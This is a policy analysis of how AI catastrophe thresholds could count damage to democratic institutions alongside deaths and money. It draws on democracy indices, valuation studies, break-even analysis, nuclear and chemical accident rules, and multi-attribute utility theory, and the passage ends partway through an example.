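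Weighting declines by population can also reverse the ranking of two countries. Hungary's score has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, about twice the American fall of 0.22 since 2023. But Hungary has about 9.5 million people and the United States has 343 million, so multiplying each fall by population makes the American decline about 17 times as large as Hungary's.

Duration and reversibility are harder to measure, because researchers can observe duration only by waiting, and judging damage to be irreversible is partly a forecast. Brazil and Poland have stopped their declines and begun to recover. The declines in Russia and Türkiye also stopped, but only because stable autocracies were in place. A measure that tracked only whether institutions were still getting worse would give the same result for all four countries.

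A law on AI also has to link the damage to an AI model. A laboratory can confirm that a nerve agent killed someone, but a democracy may decline because of an ambitious president, a compliant legislature, an economic crisis and a flood of false stories, only some of which an AI system wrote. A country's democracy score reflects all of these together, so the score alone doesn't show how much the AI system contributed.

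### Two numerical definitions

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index covers free and fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties, the rule of law, and checks on the government by courts and the legislature. Most of the underlying ratings come from experts on each country, with typically five or more experts answering each question.

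A companion dataset, Episodes of Regime Transformation, uses the electoral index to find periods of autocratization, meaning sustained decline in democracy. By default, a possible episode begins when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts once the total fall reaches 0.10 (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020, *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*). If a country drops from 0.80 to 0.78, then to 0.75 and then to 0.69, the total fall passes 0.10 in the third year, and the dataset dates the episode from the first. An episode ends if five years pass without a further fall, or if the score recovers by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 more gradually.

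The 0.10 level is meant to separate real change from measurement error, and it is far too low for a catastrophe threshold. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in such episodes of decline in 2025, including Italy and the United Kingdom. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. A threshold that required a democracy to become an autocracy would be closer to what most people mean by democratic collapse.

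The Political Instability Task Force tracks a form of institutional damage it calls "adverse regime change". In *State Failure Problem Set*, Marshall, Gurr and Harff (2019) identify most cases by a drop of at least six points within three years in a country's Polity score, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). About a third of cases instead involve a collapse of central government. They concede that any threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", but found that a six-point drop usually comes with a qualitative change, such as the end of open competition for power. Because the scores are reliable only to within two points, they individually review every case within two points of the threshold.

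The Political Instability Task Force lists 136 episodes from 1955 to 2018, about two a year. Not all were coups. Its *Consolidated Problem Set* includes, for example, Armenia in 1995 and 1996, when the president suspended the most influential opposition party and malpractice tainted the elections that followed.

Marshall and colleagues also rate each episode from 1 to 4 on violence, the failure of state authority and the collapse of democratic institutions, then average the three ratings. If officers overthrow a full democracy without violence and keep public order, the ratings are 1, 1 and 4, and the average is 2. If an autocracy collapses in widespread fighting, the ratings could be 4, 4 and 1, and the average is 3. The peaceful end of a democracy ranks as less severe mainly because two of the three ratings measure disorder.

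### The United States since 2016

The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity scores, has published dated scores for the United States with a reason for each change. The entries in the table come from its *United States*. The score didn't change between the dates shown.

| Date of change | New score | The Center's reason | Fall from the highest score in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
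| August 1974 | 10 | End of the conflicts over Vietnam and Watergate | 0 |
| November 2016 | 8 | Polarised politics after the presidential election | 2 |
| March 2019 | 7 | President rejects oversight by Congress | 3 |
| February 2020 | 6 | Purge of officials considered disloyal | 2 |
| November 2020 | 5 | President refuses to accept his election defeat | 3 |
| January 2021 | 8 | New administration returns to normal practice | 0 |
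| January 2025 | 0 | President rules by decree without regard to legal limits | 8 |

The United States' score fell by five points between 2016 and 2020, but by no more than three in any three-year period. The country crossed the threshold only on January 20, 2025, when its score fell from 8 to 0. The Center for Systemic Peace calls this a "Presidential Coup" and an adverse regime change.

Almost all of the fall comes from the Center's decision to cut its rating for limits on the president's power from 7 to 1, the rating for unlimited authority. It left its rating for how the country chooses its leaders unchanged. If it had repeated the 4 it gave for limits on the president's power in November 2020, the total score would have been about 4 or 5, and the fall would not have reached six points. The Center describes Polity as a measure of political practice, not proclamations, so it is hard to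 justify a rating of unlimited power from the evidence of inauguration day alone. An eight-point fall is also close enough to the threshold to require individual review under the Task Force's guidelines. The Task Force's public list stops in 2018, and the Center's history of the United States still shows no Task Force event.

V-Dem's data also show a steep decline in the US, but do not place it on the edge of autocracy. The US score on the electoral index fell from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.74 in 2025, with a likely range for 2025 of 0.69 to 0.79. Its score on the liberal index fell from 0.75 to 0.57, by far the largest one-year drop in American history. V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy.

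V-Dem first listed the United States as autocratizing in its 2025 data, though its researchers now date the start of the decline to 2024. V-Dem scores questions about elections only in election years, so the election scores in the 2025 index still come from 2024. If, in 2025, officials had changed how votes are counted, the index would have been slow to reflect it.

### The dispute over expert ratings

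Both sets of scores depend on judgement, and some political scientists doubt that the judges have kept the same standards over time. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, used facts that need little interpretation to look for a worldwide decline in democracy, and found little sign of one over the previous decade. Ruling parties lost elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, shrunk. Leaders were no more likely to evade term limits. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments had jailed more journalists since the early 2000s but killings of journalists had fallen.

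Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap between these facts and the expert ratings. Governments may have moved to subtler methods that such facts don't capture, or heavy news coverage of countries like Hungary may have led experts to see decline in other places too. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are consistently harsh or lenient, but it assumes that their standards don't change over time. Little and Meng think expert bias explains at least part of the gap, and that the burden of proof lies with those who claim a global decline.

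V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They say every such project faces a trade-off between covering the whole of democracy and avoiding bias. The United States shows why coverage matters. Its largest recent falls in V-Dem's data are on questions such as whether the legislature investigates the executive and how far the government tries to censor the media. A measure based on election defeats would miss these falls and show healthy competition, because the president's party lost the White House in both 2020 and 2024.

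Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* by using observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices. They found backsliding, but it was modest at most, and it began later and was weaker than some of the original indices suggest. Little and Meng (2024) say in their closing response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that everyone in the debate accepts that backsliding is happening in at least some countries.

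A catastrophe threshold depends less on the world average than on whether a particular country's decline is real, and Little and Meng accept that Hungary's is. Bias matters more for small declines. If experts' stricter standards lowered a country's index score by 0.05, a real fall of 0.05 would look like 0.10 and count as an episode. The United Kingdom may be vulnerable to this error because its decline comes largely from ratings of free expression and the media. Bias would be a much less plausible explanation for a fall of 0.3.

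### How AI developers treat manipulation

AI companies have made less progress than political scientists in defining this kind of harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists election interference and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes" under harmful manipulation. Its definition of systemic risk isn't limited to deaths and property damage, so a rigged election could qualify without either. But the framework doesn't specify how serious the interference would have to be.

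OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. This is partly convincing because the effect of an influence campaign depends on who sees it and how many accounts spread it, which testing the model can't measure. But monitoring usually begins to help only after a campaign has started, and votes already cast are hard to reverse.

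xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. It then describes specific measures for the other three and gives no such section to manipulation.

Google DeepMind went further in September 2025, when it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Evaluators can test, for example, how far conversations with a model shift people's opinions, but the framework doesn't define how much resulting damage to an election or a court would count as severe harm.

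AI can also damage institutions in ways other than manipulation. Nord and colleagues found that 32 of the 44 autocratizing governments had increased media censorship and 30 had increased repression of civil society. A model could help a government find and arrest its critics without persuading anybody, so tests of manipulation would miss this danger.

### Slow damage and the single-incident rule

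California's law counts only harm from a single incident. Such a rule could work for a coup. Since 2000, only six one-year falls on V-Dem's liberal index have been larger than the American fall in 2025. In five cases the military staged a coup, and in the sixth Tunisia's president seized extra powers.

Most declines are slower. Hungary's score on the same index fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023, according to EPICENTER's *Autocracy Playbook* (2026). The sharpest losses were in freedom of expression, judicial independence and clean elections, and the government weakened each of them through specific laws. A lawyer applying the single-incident rule would have to pick one of those laws, and none accounts for the 0.45 fall on its own.

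A three-year limit can also miss slow declines. Six points on the Polity scale is 30 percent of its range. At Hungary's average pace of 0.03 a year, a country would need more than nine years to fall by the same share of V-Dem's index. Cambodia declined even more slowly, with yearly losses since 2015 so small that V-Dem added it to its list of autocratizing countries only with the 2025 data.

### Three possible substitutes

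Lawmakers could instead name an event that anyone can verify, such as the cancellation of a national election. Officials would know within hours that it had happened. But many governments that have dismantled democracy still hold elections. In V-Dem's data, 57 of the world's 92 autocracies, including Hungary, hold multiparty elections for the executive.

The test would also count cancellations that may protect democracy. Ukraine postponed the presidential election due in 2024 because of Russia's invasion. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services reported a coordinated online campaign for one candidate. Romanians voted again the following May. A rule that allowed one year for a replacement election would exclude Romania's case but still include Ukraine's, so it would need an exception for war, and an ambitious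 president could abuse that exception.

A second option is a court ruling that the government ignores. This is closer to the kind of damage V-Dem recorded in the United States, but governments seldom announce that they are defying a court. They appeal, delay or comply in part. A workable version might require a final ruling from the highest court, a deadline and a clear failure to act. Rulings also differ in importance, since ignoring an order to pay one pension is much less serious than ignoring an order to seat an elected parliament. And courts may stop ruling against a government once it has filled them with its supporters, in which case the worst damage would produce no ignored rulings.

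The third option is to require that an index fall sharply and stay low for several years. Suppose the threshold is a fall of 0.3 on the liberal index that persists for three years. Among the ten largest current declines that began from a period of stability, only those of Hungary, Serbia and India have reached 0.3, while the American decline is 0.22. This threshold would therefore pick out a few very serious cases, and it would not depend on any one law or election.

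Its main weakness is delay, because all three of those declines began about sixteen years ago. Even if the required fall were only 0.1, the three-year condition would keep the United States from qualifying until the 2027 data came out, probably in early 2028. V-Dem also recalculates past scores every year, so a later revision could undo the finding. And a country that starts at 0.25 can't fall by 0.3, however harsh its government becomes.

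These delays rule out using a sustained fall as the trigger for halting a model, but they matter less for forecasting. Researchers could ask forecasters how likely it is that the score of a country with more than 50 million people will fall by 0.3 before 2035 and stay that low for three years. That question would eventually have a clear answer, whereas a question about "authoritarian lock-in" might never have one.

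Records of individual events could give earlier warning. Democratic Erosion (2025), a consortium of researchers, recommends them for studying how erosion happens in practice, though they are hard to use for comparing countries. The consortium's event dataset includes coups and refusals to accept election results. It covers only countries whose liberal index has already fallen far enough to qualify, so it would need wider coverage to give warning in a stable democracy.

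Whichever indicator lawmakers chose, investigators would still need to show that a model contributed to the damage. Suppose a candidate wins by 40,000 votes after an AI-run campaign reaches 3 million people. The campaign decided the result if it persuaded just over 20,000 people, about 0.7 percent of those it reached, to switch from the losing candidate to the winner. An ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of two or three percentage points, so it could not detect an effect that small. Investigators could more easily show that a model wrote most of the messages. That might satisfy California's test of material contribution, even without proof that the messages changed the result.

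## Should damage to institutions be traded against lives and money?

Officials already trade damage to institutions against lives and money whenever they set a budget, so the dispute is mostly about whether to do it openly and with numbers. Economists have tried to value democracy in two main ways, and their results differ roughly tenfold. Many people think such estimates are impossible or wrong. Setting a catastrophe threshold doesn't require an exact price, because a legislator only has to judge whether, for example, a rigged national election is worse than 50 deaths.

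### The case for trading

Suppose a state has $50 million to spend on either a road barrier that should prevent five deaths or replacements for unreliable voting machines. Whichever they choose, legislators are weighing safer elections against five lives, even if none of them would put it that way. Buying the machines, for example, implies that safer elections are worth at least five lives. Anyone with a limited budget has to make choices like this, although they don't reveal an exact exchange rate.

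Leaving a harm without a number can amount to giving it no weight. California's SB 53 sets no level for institutional damage, so no amount of it can bring an event closer to the law's threshold. Similarly, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes yearly totals of the costs and benefits of regulations. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy research group, these totals leave out nearly all homeland security rules because the rules' benefits depend on guesses about future terrorist attacks. The Center treats this as a reason to keep cost-benefit analysis out of national security. Someone who favours pricing could instead argue for estimating those benefits, since the totals don't show what the rules protect.

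### How much income would replace free elections?

*Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of three countries, designed to measure how much people value free elections. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies varied at random in six ways, including whether they had free elections and how much the respondent would earn there.

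The researchers then divided the effect of free elections on the ratings by the effect of income. If free elections added 2 points and extra income equal to the national average added 1 point, free elections would be worth 200 percent of average income. The table gives the extra income that would make up for losing each feature, as a share of average income.

| Feature lost | Brazil | France | United States |
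|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health insurance | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Effort mattering more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |

The American figure for free elections is about $13,200 a month. About three-quarters of respondents would prefer the society with elections if everything else were equal, and most of the others opposed democracy only weakly.

These figures are extrapolations, because the incomes in the survey ran only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average and nobody was asked about tripling their pay. The calculation also assumes that each extra dollar matters as much as the one before. Adserà and colleagues think extra income matters less to richer people, in which case the true figures should be higher. The results also depend on whether people rate societies or choose between them. In France and Brazil, free elections raised the chance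 that someone chose a society by about 40 percentage points, while extra income equal to the national average raised it by about 10. These choices suggest that free elections are worth around 400 percent of average income, well above the value based on ratings.

The survey also asked about a complete absence of free elections, whereas most institutional damage is partial. Adserà and colleagues note that voters in other experiments tolerated smaller violations of democratic rules fairly readily, so a tenth of the damage may not mean a tenth of the loss to each citizen.

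The figure is also hard to apply to a whole population. If 265 million American adults each needed $158,000 a year, the total would be about $42 trillion, more than the country produces. That total doesn't show what the country could pay to keep elections, because the survey estimates what one person would want in return for losing them.

### What democracy does to income

The other approach uses economic growth instead of what people say they want. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20 percent in the long run. The data cover 1960 to 2010, and the gain takes roughly 30 years to appear, according to the same economists' summary for the World Economic Forum, *Does democracy boost economic growth?* (2014).

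Simply comparing democracies with autocracies would be misleading, because rich countries may be more likely to become democratic and an economic crisis may bring down a dictator. The economists used three methods to deal with this. First, they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for the path of GDP before each change. Second, they compared countries that became democracies with similar countries that did not but had been about as likely to, judging by their recent GDP. Third, they used regional waves of democratization, which can push a country towards democracy for reasons outside its own economy. All three methods gave similar results. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the gains seem to come from more investment in capital, schooling and health.

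If losing democracy reversed the gain, income would end up about 17 percent lower. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $5 trillion a year. Even a $600 billion economy would lose $100 billion a year, which is the catastrophic level for financial loss in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Yet the survey's rubric puts an authoritarian takeover one level lower, under "severe". On these figures, lost income alone could eventually make a takeover in any large economy count as a catastrophe.

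That calculation assumes that income falls after a country loses democracy just as it rises after a country gains it, which the study did not test. A country keeps its schools and factories when elections end, so income might fall more slowly than it rose. The study also classes each country as either a democracy or not, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a partial decline like the one V-Dem recorded in the United States in 2025.

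A more basic problem is that this method counts only the money democracy brings. It leaves out the value of being able to remove a government or criticise it without going to prison. If the economists had found that dictatorship raised incomes by 20 percent, the method would have counted a coup as a benefit.

### No unit, no comparison, or no right to compare

People who object to these estimates may be making any of three claims:

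- Institutional damage, deaths and money have no common unit.
- Nobody can compare them at all, even to say which harm is worse.
- People can compare them but should not.

The word "incommensurable" can mean any of these. Ruth Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used it for a "jumble of loosely related ideas".

The claim about units is probably right. Nobody has found a natural way to convert points on V-Dem's index into deaths, for example. But people can rank outcomes without a common unit. Almost everyone would agree that a million deaths are worse than a week's delay to a town council election, and that a permanent world dictatorship is worse than one broken leg. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* treats incomparability, where two options can't be ranked, as a more serious problem than the lack of a common unit,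 because it leaves no basis for choosing between them.

Some pairs of harms are much harder to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Similarly, someone may be unable to say whether a bloodless coup in a country of 5 million people is worse than an attack that kills 2,000. If the two were equally bad, an attack that killed 2,010 would be worse than the coup, but most people probably still couldn't say which was worse.

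Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Chang allows that they may instead be on a par, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Or people may not know enough about how the coup would turn out. Whichever explanation is right, lawmakers have to pick one level from a defensible range. Having to pick is a weak reason to leave institutional damage out of a threshold, because nobody has shown that 50 is the uniquely correct number of casualties either.

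The claim that comparing is wrong needs a different reply. Raz thinks some commitments consist partly in refusing certain comparisons. A person who would name a price for a friendship has misunderstood what friendship is, and the same might be true of loyalty to a country. Elizabeth Anderson makes a related argument in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), that goods differ in how people should value them, not only in how much. People use a tool, respect a fellow citizen and love a child, and in her view a price suits only things for use. She also objects that cost-benefit analysis treats people as consumers with private preferences, when public decisions call for citizens to give each other reasons.

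Anderson's argument is good against taking a price for democracy straight from a survey. It is much weaker against a legislature that debates whether a rigged election is as grave as 50 deaths and then votes, since that is close to the public reasoning she wants. Assigning a severity level to a harm also doesn't permit anyone to cause it. If a law gives a cancelled election the same severity level as 1,000 deaths, a president still may not cancel one to save 1,001 people. But a president might well cite the number to defend doing so, which is a reason to state what the ranking is for.

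### Taboo trade-offs

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people react to such comparisons. They asked politically active American students about buying ordinary things, such as food and legal services, and things that many people think should not be for sale, including votes, US citizenship, the right to a jury trial, body organs and adoption rights. Outrage averaged 4.48 on a seven-point scale for the forbidden purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians, however, hardly objected to any of them.

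In a second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital manager. In half of the versions, he could either save a five-year-old boy or spend $1 million on other hospital needs. Readers were more outraged if he thought about it for a long time (4.48) than if he decided quickly (3.23), and they judged him more harshly for the long thought even when he saved the boy. In the other versions, he had to choose which of two boys to save, and readers were less outraged if he thought for a long time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37).

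People may therefore sympathize more with an official who weighs elections against lives than with one who weighs them against dollars. But the two comparisons are hard to keep separate. If a legislature treats a rigged election as being as bad as 1,000 deaths, and transport officials value preventing each death at $14.2 million, anyone can multiply the two figures and value preventing the rigged election at $14.2 billion.

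Outrage is also a poor guide to whether a comparison is wrong. The hospital's $1 million might have bought equipment that saved several other children, which would make the choice one between lives. And as Tetlock and colleagues point out, people who claim to place infinite value on something may not choose as if they do. The experiments are better evidence of a political problem, which is that legislators who published a price for democracy would probably be attacked for calculating it, whatever the figure.

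Espeland and Stevens also treat commensuration as a form of power. Whoever designs the scale decides which parts of an institution count. If a law used a democracy index that gave most weight to elections, a government could protect its score by holding regular votes while it took over the courts. Calling something incommensurable can be a use of power too, because an agency that describes its work as beyond price may avoid justifying its budget.

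### Break-even analysis

When US agencies can't put a money value on an important benefit, the Office of Management and Budget tells them to use break-even analysis. They should ask how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost, according to the guidance quoted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). The research organisation RAND applied the method to a rule on travel documents at US land borders. Officials also used it for an aircraft security rule whose benefits they thought they probably couldn't measure. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that reviews regulations, judged this "about as good as it can do".

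For example, a Justice Department rule from January 2025 restricts certain foreign countries' access to Americans' sensitive personal data. *Department of Justice* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reports a cost of about $459 million a year. The department expects large benefits to national security but finds them hard to quantify. Some of the benefits are political. SecurityWeek quotes the department's warning that foreign governments could use the data to intimidate activists and journalists and to curb political opposition.

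Suppose the rule's only benefit is a lower chance of one serious campaign of intimidation. To break even, preventing that campaign must be worth the rule's yearly cost divided by the reduction in the campaign's yearly probability. The table gives this break-even value for a population of 343 million, with each death valued at $14.2 million.

| Fall in the yearly chance | How bad the harm must be | Per US resident | Equivalent in deaths |
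|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | $9.2 billion | $27 | 650 |
| 1 percentage point | $45.9 billion | $134 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 percentage points | $459 billion | $1,340 | 32,000 |

If the rule also prevented $200 million of ordinary fraud each year, the political benefit would have to cover only the remaining $259 million. The figure in the middle row would then fall to $25.9 billion.

Officials only have to decide whether avoiding the campaign is worth more than, for example, $134 per person, not exactly what political freedom is worth. But the break-even figure depends heavily on how much the rule lowers the risk, which alone explains the fiftyfold difference between the top and bottom rows. An agency that wants a rule could therefore choose a probability that favors it. The National Academies warn that none of OMB's methods, including break-even analysis, addresses by itself the link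 between a rule and its expected benefits.

The method is easier to apply to a catastrophe threshold, because a threshold concerns only how bad an event is, not how likely it is. California's $1 billion is about $2.90 for each American. If Americans would pay more than that on average to prevent a rigged national election, they should regard it as worse than a $1 billion loss. The law's 50 deaths, valued at $14.2 million each, come to about $2.10 per person. The survey's $100 billion is about $290 per person, and its million deaths are about $41,000. Counting a rigged election as a catastrophe is therefore fairly easy to defend under a threshold as low as California's, and much harder under one set at a million deaths.

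### Separate levels, strict priority and side-by-side reporting

Lawmakers who don't want to put a dollar value on institutional damage could give it a separate level in an either-or threshold. They would only have to decide that the damage is bad enough to justify the legal duty. For a law like SB 53, this is probably the best choice, provided that officials can verify the event the law names. As with every either-or threshold, though, harms that fall just short of their separate levels would not be combined.

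Another option is strict priority, under which any institutional damage outranks any number of deaths or dollars. This is hard to accept because it would put a programme that cut the chance of a stolen election by one in a billion ahead of one that saved 10,000 lives. It still appeals to people who regard democracy as sacred, and it makes decisions simple. *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, in The MIT Press Reader, explains that a sacred value lets people avoid weighing one thing against another.

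Giving lives strict priority has the opposite problem. Institutional damage would affect the choice only when two options had exactly the same expected death toll, which almost never happens.

Strict priority for elections also doesn't seem to match what many voters want. Adserà and colleagues calculated from their results that a slight majority of French respondents would choose a society without free elections over a democracy if the first had public health insurance and valued effort over connections, and the democracy did neither. A legislature could limit the priority to the worst damage, such as the permanent end of free elections, but it would then have to explain why damage just short of that gets no priority.

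Analysts can also report deaths, money and institutional damage side by side and let decision-makers weigh them. This keeps information that a single score would hide, and it would have made the survey's estimates easier to interpret. However, this doesn't establish whether an event passes a threshold, and a minister may ignore one of the three measures without saying so.

A break-even figure makes that harder. Suppose one safety programme would prevent 300 deaths on average, and another costing the same would lower the chance of an authoritarian takeover by one percentage point. The analyst can report both results and add that the second programme is better only if a takeover is worse than 30,000 deaths. A minister who chose the first programme would then have to defend the view that a takeover is no worse than 30,000 deaths.

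## How can the three kinds of harm be combined?

An attack that kills 51 people and damages nothing passes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but an attack that kills 45 people and causes $900 million of property damage doesn't. Those two levels imply a rate of $20 million per death, at which the first attack causes $1.02 billion of harm and the second causes $1.8 billion. A threshold can avoid this result by adding different harms together, but whoever writes it then has to choose an exchange rate openly and decide whether harms are worse when they happen together.

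### Either-or, all-of and combined rules

An event meets an either-or threshold if any one harm passes its own level, so heavy damage that is below its level can't make up for a death toll that falls just short. An event meets an all-of threshold only if every harm passes its level. A combined index turns all the harms into one score and sets a single level for it. The table applies these rules to five invented events. The index counts each death as $20 million and requires a total of more than $1 billion.

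| Event | Either-or | All-of | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths, no damage | Passes | Fails | Passes ($1.02 billion) |
| 45 deaths, $900 million | Fails | Fails | Passes ($1.8 billion) |
| 26 deaths, $500 million | Fails | Fails | Passes ($1.02 billion) |
| 20 deaths, $590 million | Fails | Fails | Fails ($0.99 billion) |
| 60 deaths, $1.2 billion | Passes | Passes | Passes ($2.4 billion) |

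Any event that passes this either-or threshold also passes the index, so switching to the index would widen the law. Legislators who wanted to include near misses without widening the law as much could raise the index level to $1.5 billion. The attack with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage would still count, but an attack that caused no damage would have to kill 76 people. An index still leaves some near misses, as the event with 20 deaths shows.

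An index needs a number for institutional damage, whereas an either-or threshold needs only a description of it. A threshold that required all three kinds of harm would work poorly, because a pandemic that killed a million people would not meet it if courts and elections kept working. Requiring several conditions together makes more sense when they combine harm with a different kind of test, such as what caused the harm.

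### Three Mile Island

US nuclear law has used an all-of rule of this sort since the 1960s. After an accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". People who claim compensation then no longer have to prove that the plant's operator was negligent, though they still have to prove their losses and show that the accident caused them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, an accident must meet two criteria:

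- **Radiation outside the site.** Someone must have received, or been at risk of, a dose above a set level, such as 20 rems to the whole body. Contaminated ground above a set level also counts.
- **Damage outside the site.** Either five people must die or go to hospital within 30 days, or the damage must reach $5 million in total or $2.5 million for one person. A total of $1 million is enough if at least 50 people each lose $5,000 or more.

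The rule therefore requires both criteria to be met, and each criterion is met if any one of its conditions is. Its damage thresholds date from 1968 and imply a rate of $1 million per death or hospital stay.

The NRC had to apply the rule after an accident on March 28, 1979, badly damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and some people living nearby left their homes. In its decision (Federal Register, 1980), the Commission accepted that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance" but ruled that it did not meet the legal definition. The highest dose anyone received was probably about 75 millirems, less than a two-hundredth of the 20-rem level. NRC staff also calculated the dose for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was highest, and even that dose was below 20 rems.

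The accident would probably have met the damage criterion. By 2000, victims had received more than $70 million in damages and expenses, mostly for evacuation costs, according to the NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). That is 14 times the $5 million level, and the rule counts money spent on appropriate protective measures as damage. But the Commission made no finding on damage, because the accident had already failed the radiation criterion, which was enough to disqualify it.

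The rule's radiation levels were set so low that an accident was thought "extremely unlikely" to meet the damage criterion without exceeding them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. At Three Mile Island, the damage was mostly inside the plant and little radiation escaped, but the evacuation was still expensive.

The Commission was right if the rule exists to help people harmed by radiation recover money quickly, and people had already received compensation for most of the evacuation costs by 1980. But if the rule is meant to help anyone who suffers from a serious nuclear accident, the decision was a mistake, because the radiation criterion excluded people with claims for lost business, lower property values and mental suffering, who could still sue, but only under ordinary law.

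The advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the NRC in July 1979 to declare the Three Mile Island accident extraordinary and to change the criteria. In 1985 the NRC proposed three alternatives, one of which would have replaced the two criteria with a single test based on radiation. It withdrew all three in 2000, partly because the law requires separate findings on radiation and damage. Public Citizen complained in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) that the reply had taken two decades.

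California's SB 53 has a similar structure, because an event must both involve one of the listed kinds of conduct and pass a level of harm. Legislators may have expected most AI disasters with more than 50 casualties to involve such conduct, much as the NRC expected radiation to accompany damage. But a deadly accident at a chemical plant run by a model would probably not involve any of the listed conduct.

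The Federal Register notice describes the NRC's radiation levels as a guide to what "substantial" means, with some allowance for measurement error. A realistic estimate in the tens of rems would have been enough, even if it might have been slightly too high. But the NRC refused to allow more discretion than that, since unlimited discretion would defeat the purpose of setting levels in advance. A similar allowance in an AI law would help with an event that might have killed either 49 or 52 people, but not with one that certainly killed 45 and also caused $900 million of damage.

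### The Seveso criteria

The EU's Seveso III Directive, which regulates industrial sites that hold dangerous chemicals, relies on an either-or threshold. Its annex *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission* contains 17 separate tests, and a member state must report an accident that meets any one of them. They include:

- one death
- six people injured on the site, or one person outside it, who spend at least 24 hours in hospital
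- an evacuation of more than two hours that adds up to at least 500 person-hours
- long-term damage to half a hectare of protected habitat
- €2 million of property damage on the site, or €500,000 outside it
- effects in another country

The evacuation test is a small combined index that multiplies people by hours, so evacuating 100 people for five hours counts the same as evacuating 200 people for two and a half. This is easy to defend because both numbers describe one kind of harm. The directive does not add person-hours to euros or hectares.

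The test for effects in another country has no number, but it works alongside the numerical tests because officials can usually tell whether an accident's effects have crossed a border. A cancelled national election could serve as a similar test in an AI threshold.

An accident that injured five workers, caused 450 person-hours of evacuation and did €450,000 of damage outside the site would narrowly fail each of those tests. The annex covers such cases with a further request that countries report accidents and near misses of "particular technical interest". This suits a reporting system, where an unnecessary report does little harm, but it would work badly for a law that halts a model or fines its developer, because the developer couldn't know in advance which events an official would find interesting.

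### How to build a combined index

Multi-attribute utility theory is the best-known method for combining unlike things into one index, and Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is its standard textbook. The theory is meant for people choosing between options with several conflicting aims and uncertain results. Its "attributes" correspond here to deaths, financial losses and institutional damage.

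The analyst first gives each dimension a score, v, from 0 for no damage to 1 for the worst level considered. If the range for deaths is 0 to 1,000, then 1,000 deaths score 1, but 500 deaths need not score 0.5. The analyst finds the scores in between by asking people to compare certain losses with gambles. Suppose someone thinks 600 certain deaths would be as bad as a coin toss between no deaths and 1,000. The coin toss has an average score of 0.5, so 600 deaths also score 0.5. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) gives the example of fish in a stream. Most people would rather lose half of them for certain than take an even chance of losing all or none, so losing half should score less than 0.5.

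Each dimension also gets a weight, k, which is the overall severity of an event in which that dimension is at its worst and the others are undamaged. In the simplest version, overall severity V is a weighted sum:

V = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + k₃v₃

The weights add up to 1, so the severity V is 1 when all three kinds of harm are at their worst. If deaths, money and institutions have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, an event that scores 0.5 for deaths, 1 for money and 0 for institutions has a V of 0.25 + 0.2, or 0.45.

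Simple addition is valid only under a condition called additive independence, which means that it doesn't matter whether harms happen together or separately. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides based on Keeney and Raiffa's book, gives a test for it. Applied to catastrophes, the test asks someone to compare two gambles:

- **Together.** There is a 50 percent chance of 1,000 deaths and the collapse of the courts, and a 50 percent chance of no harm.
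- **Apart.** There is a 50 percent chance of 1,000 deaths alone, and a 50 percent chance that the courts collapse and nobody dies.

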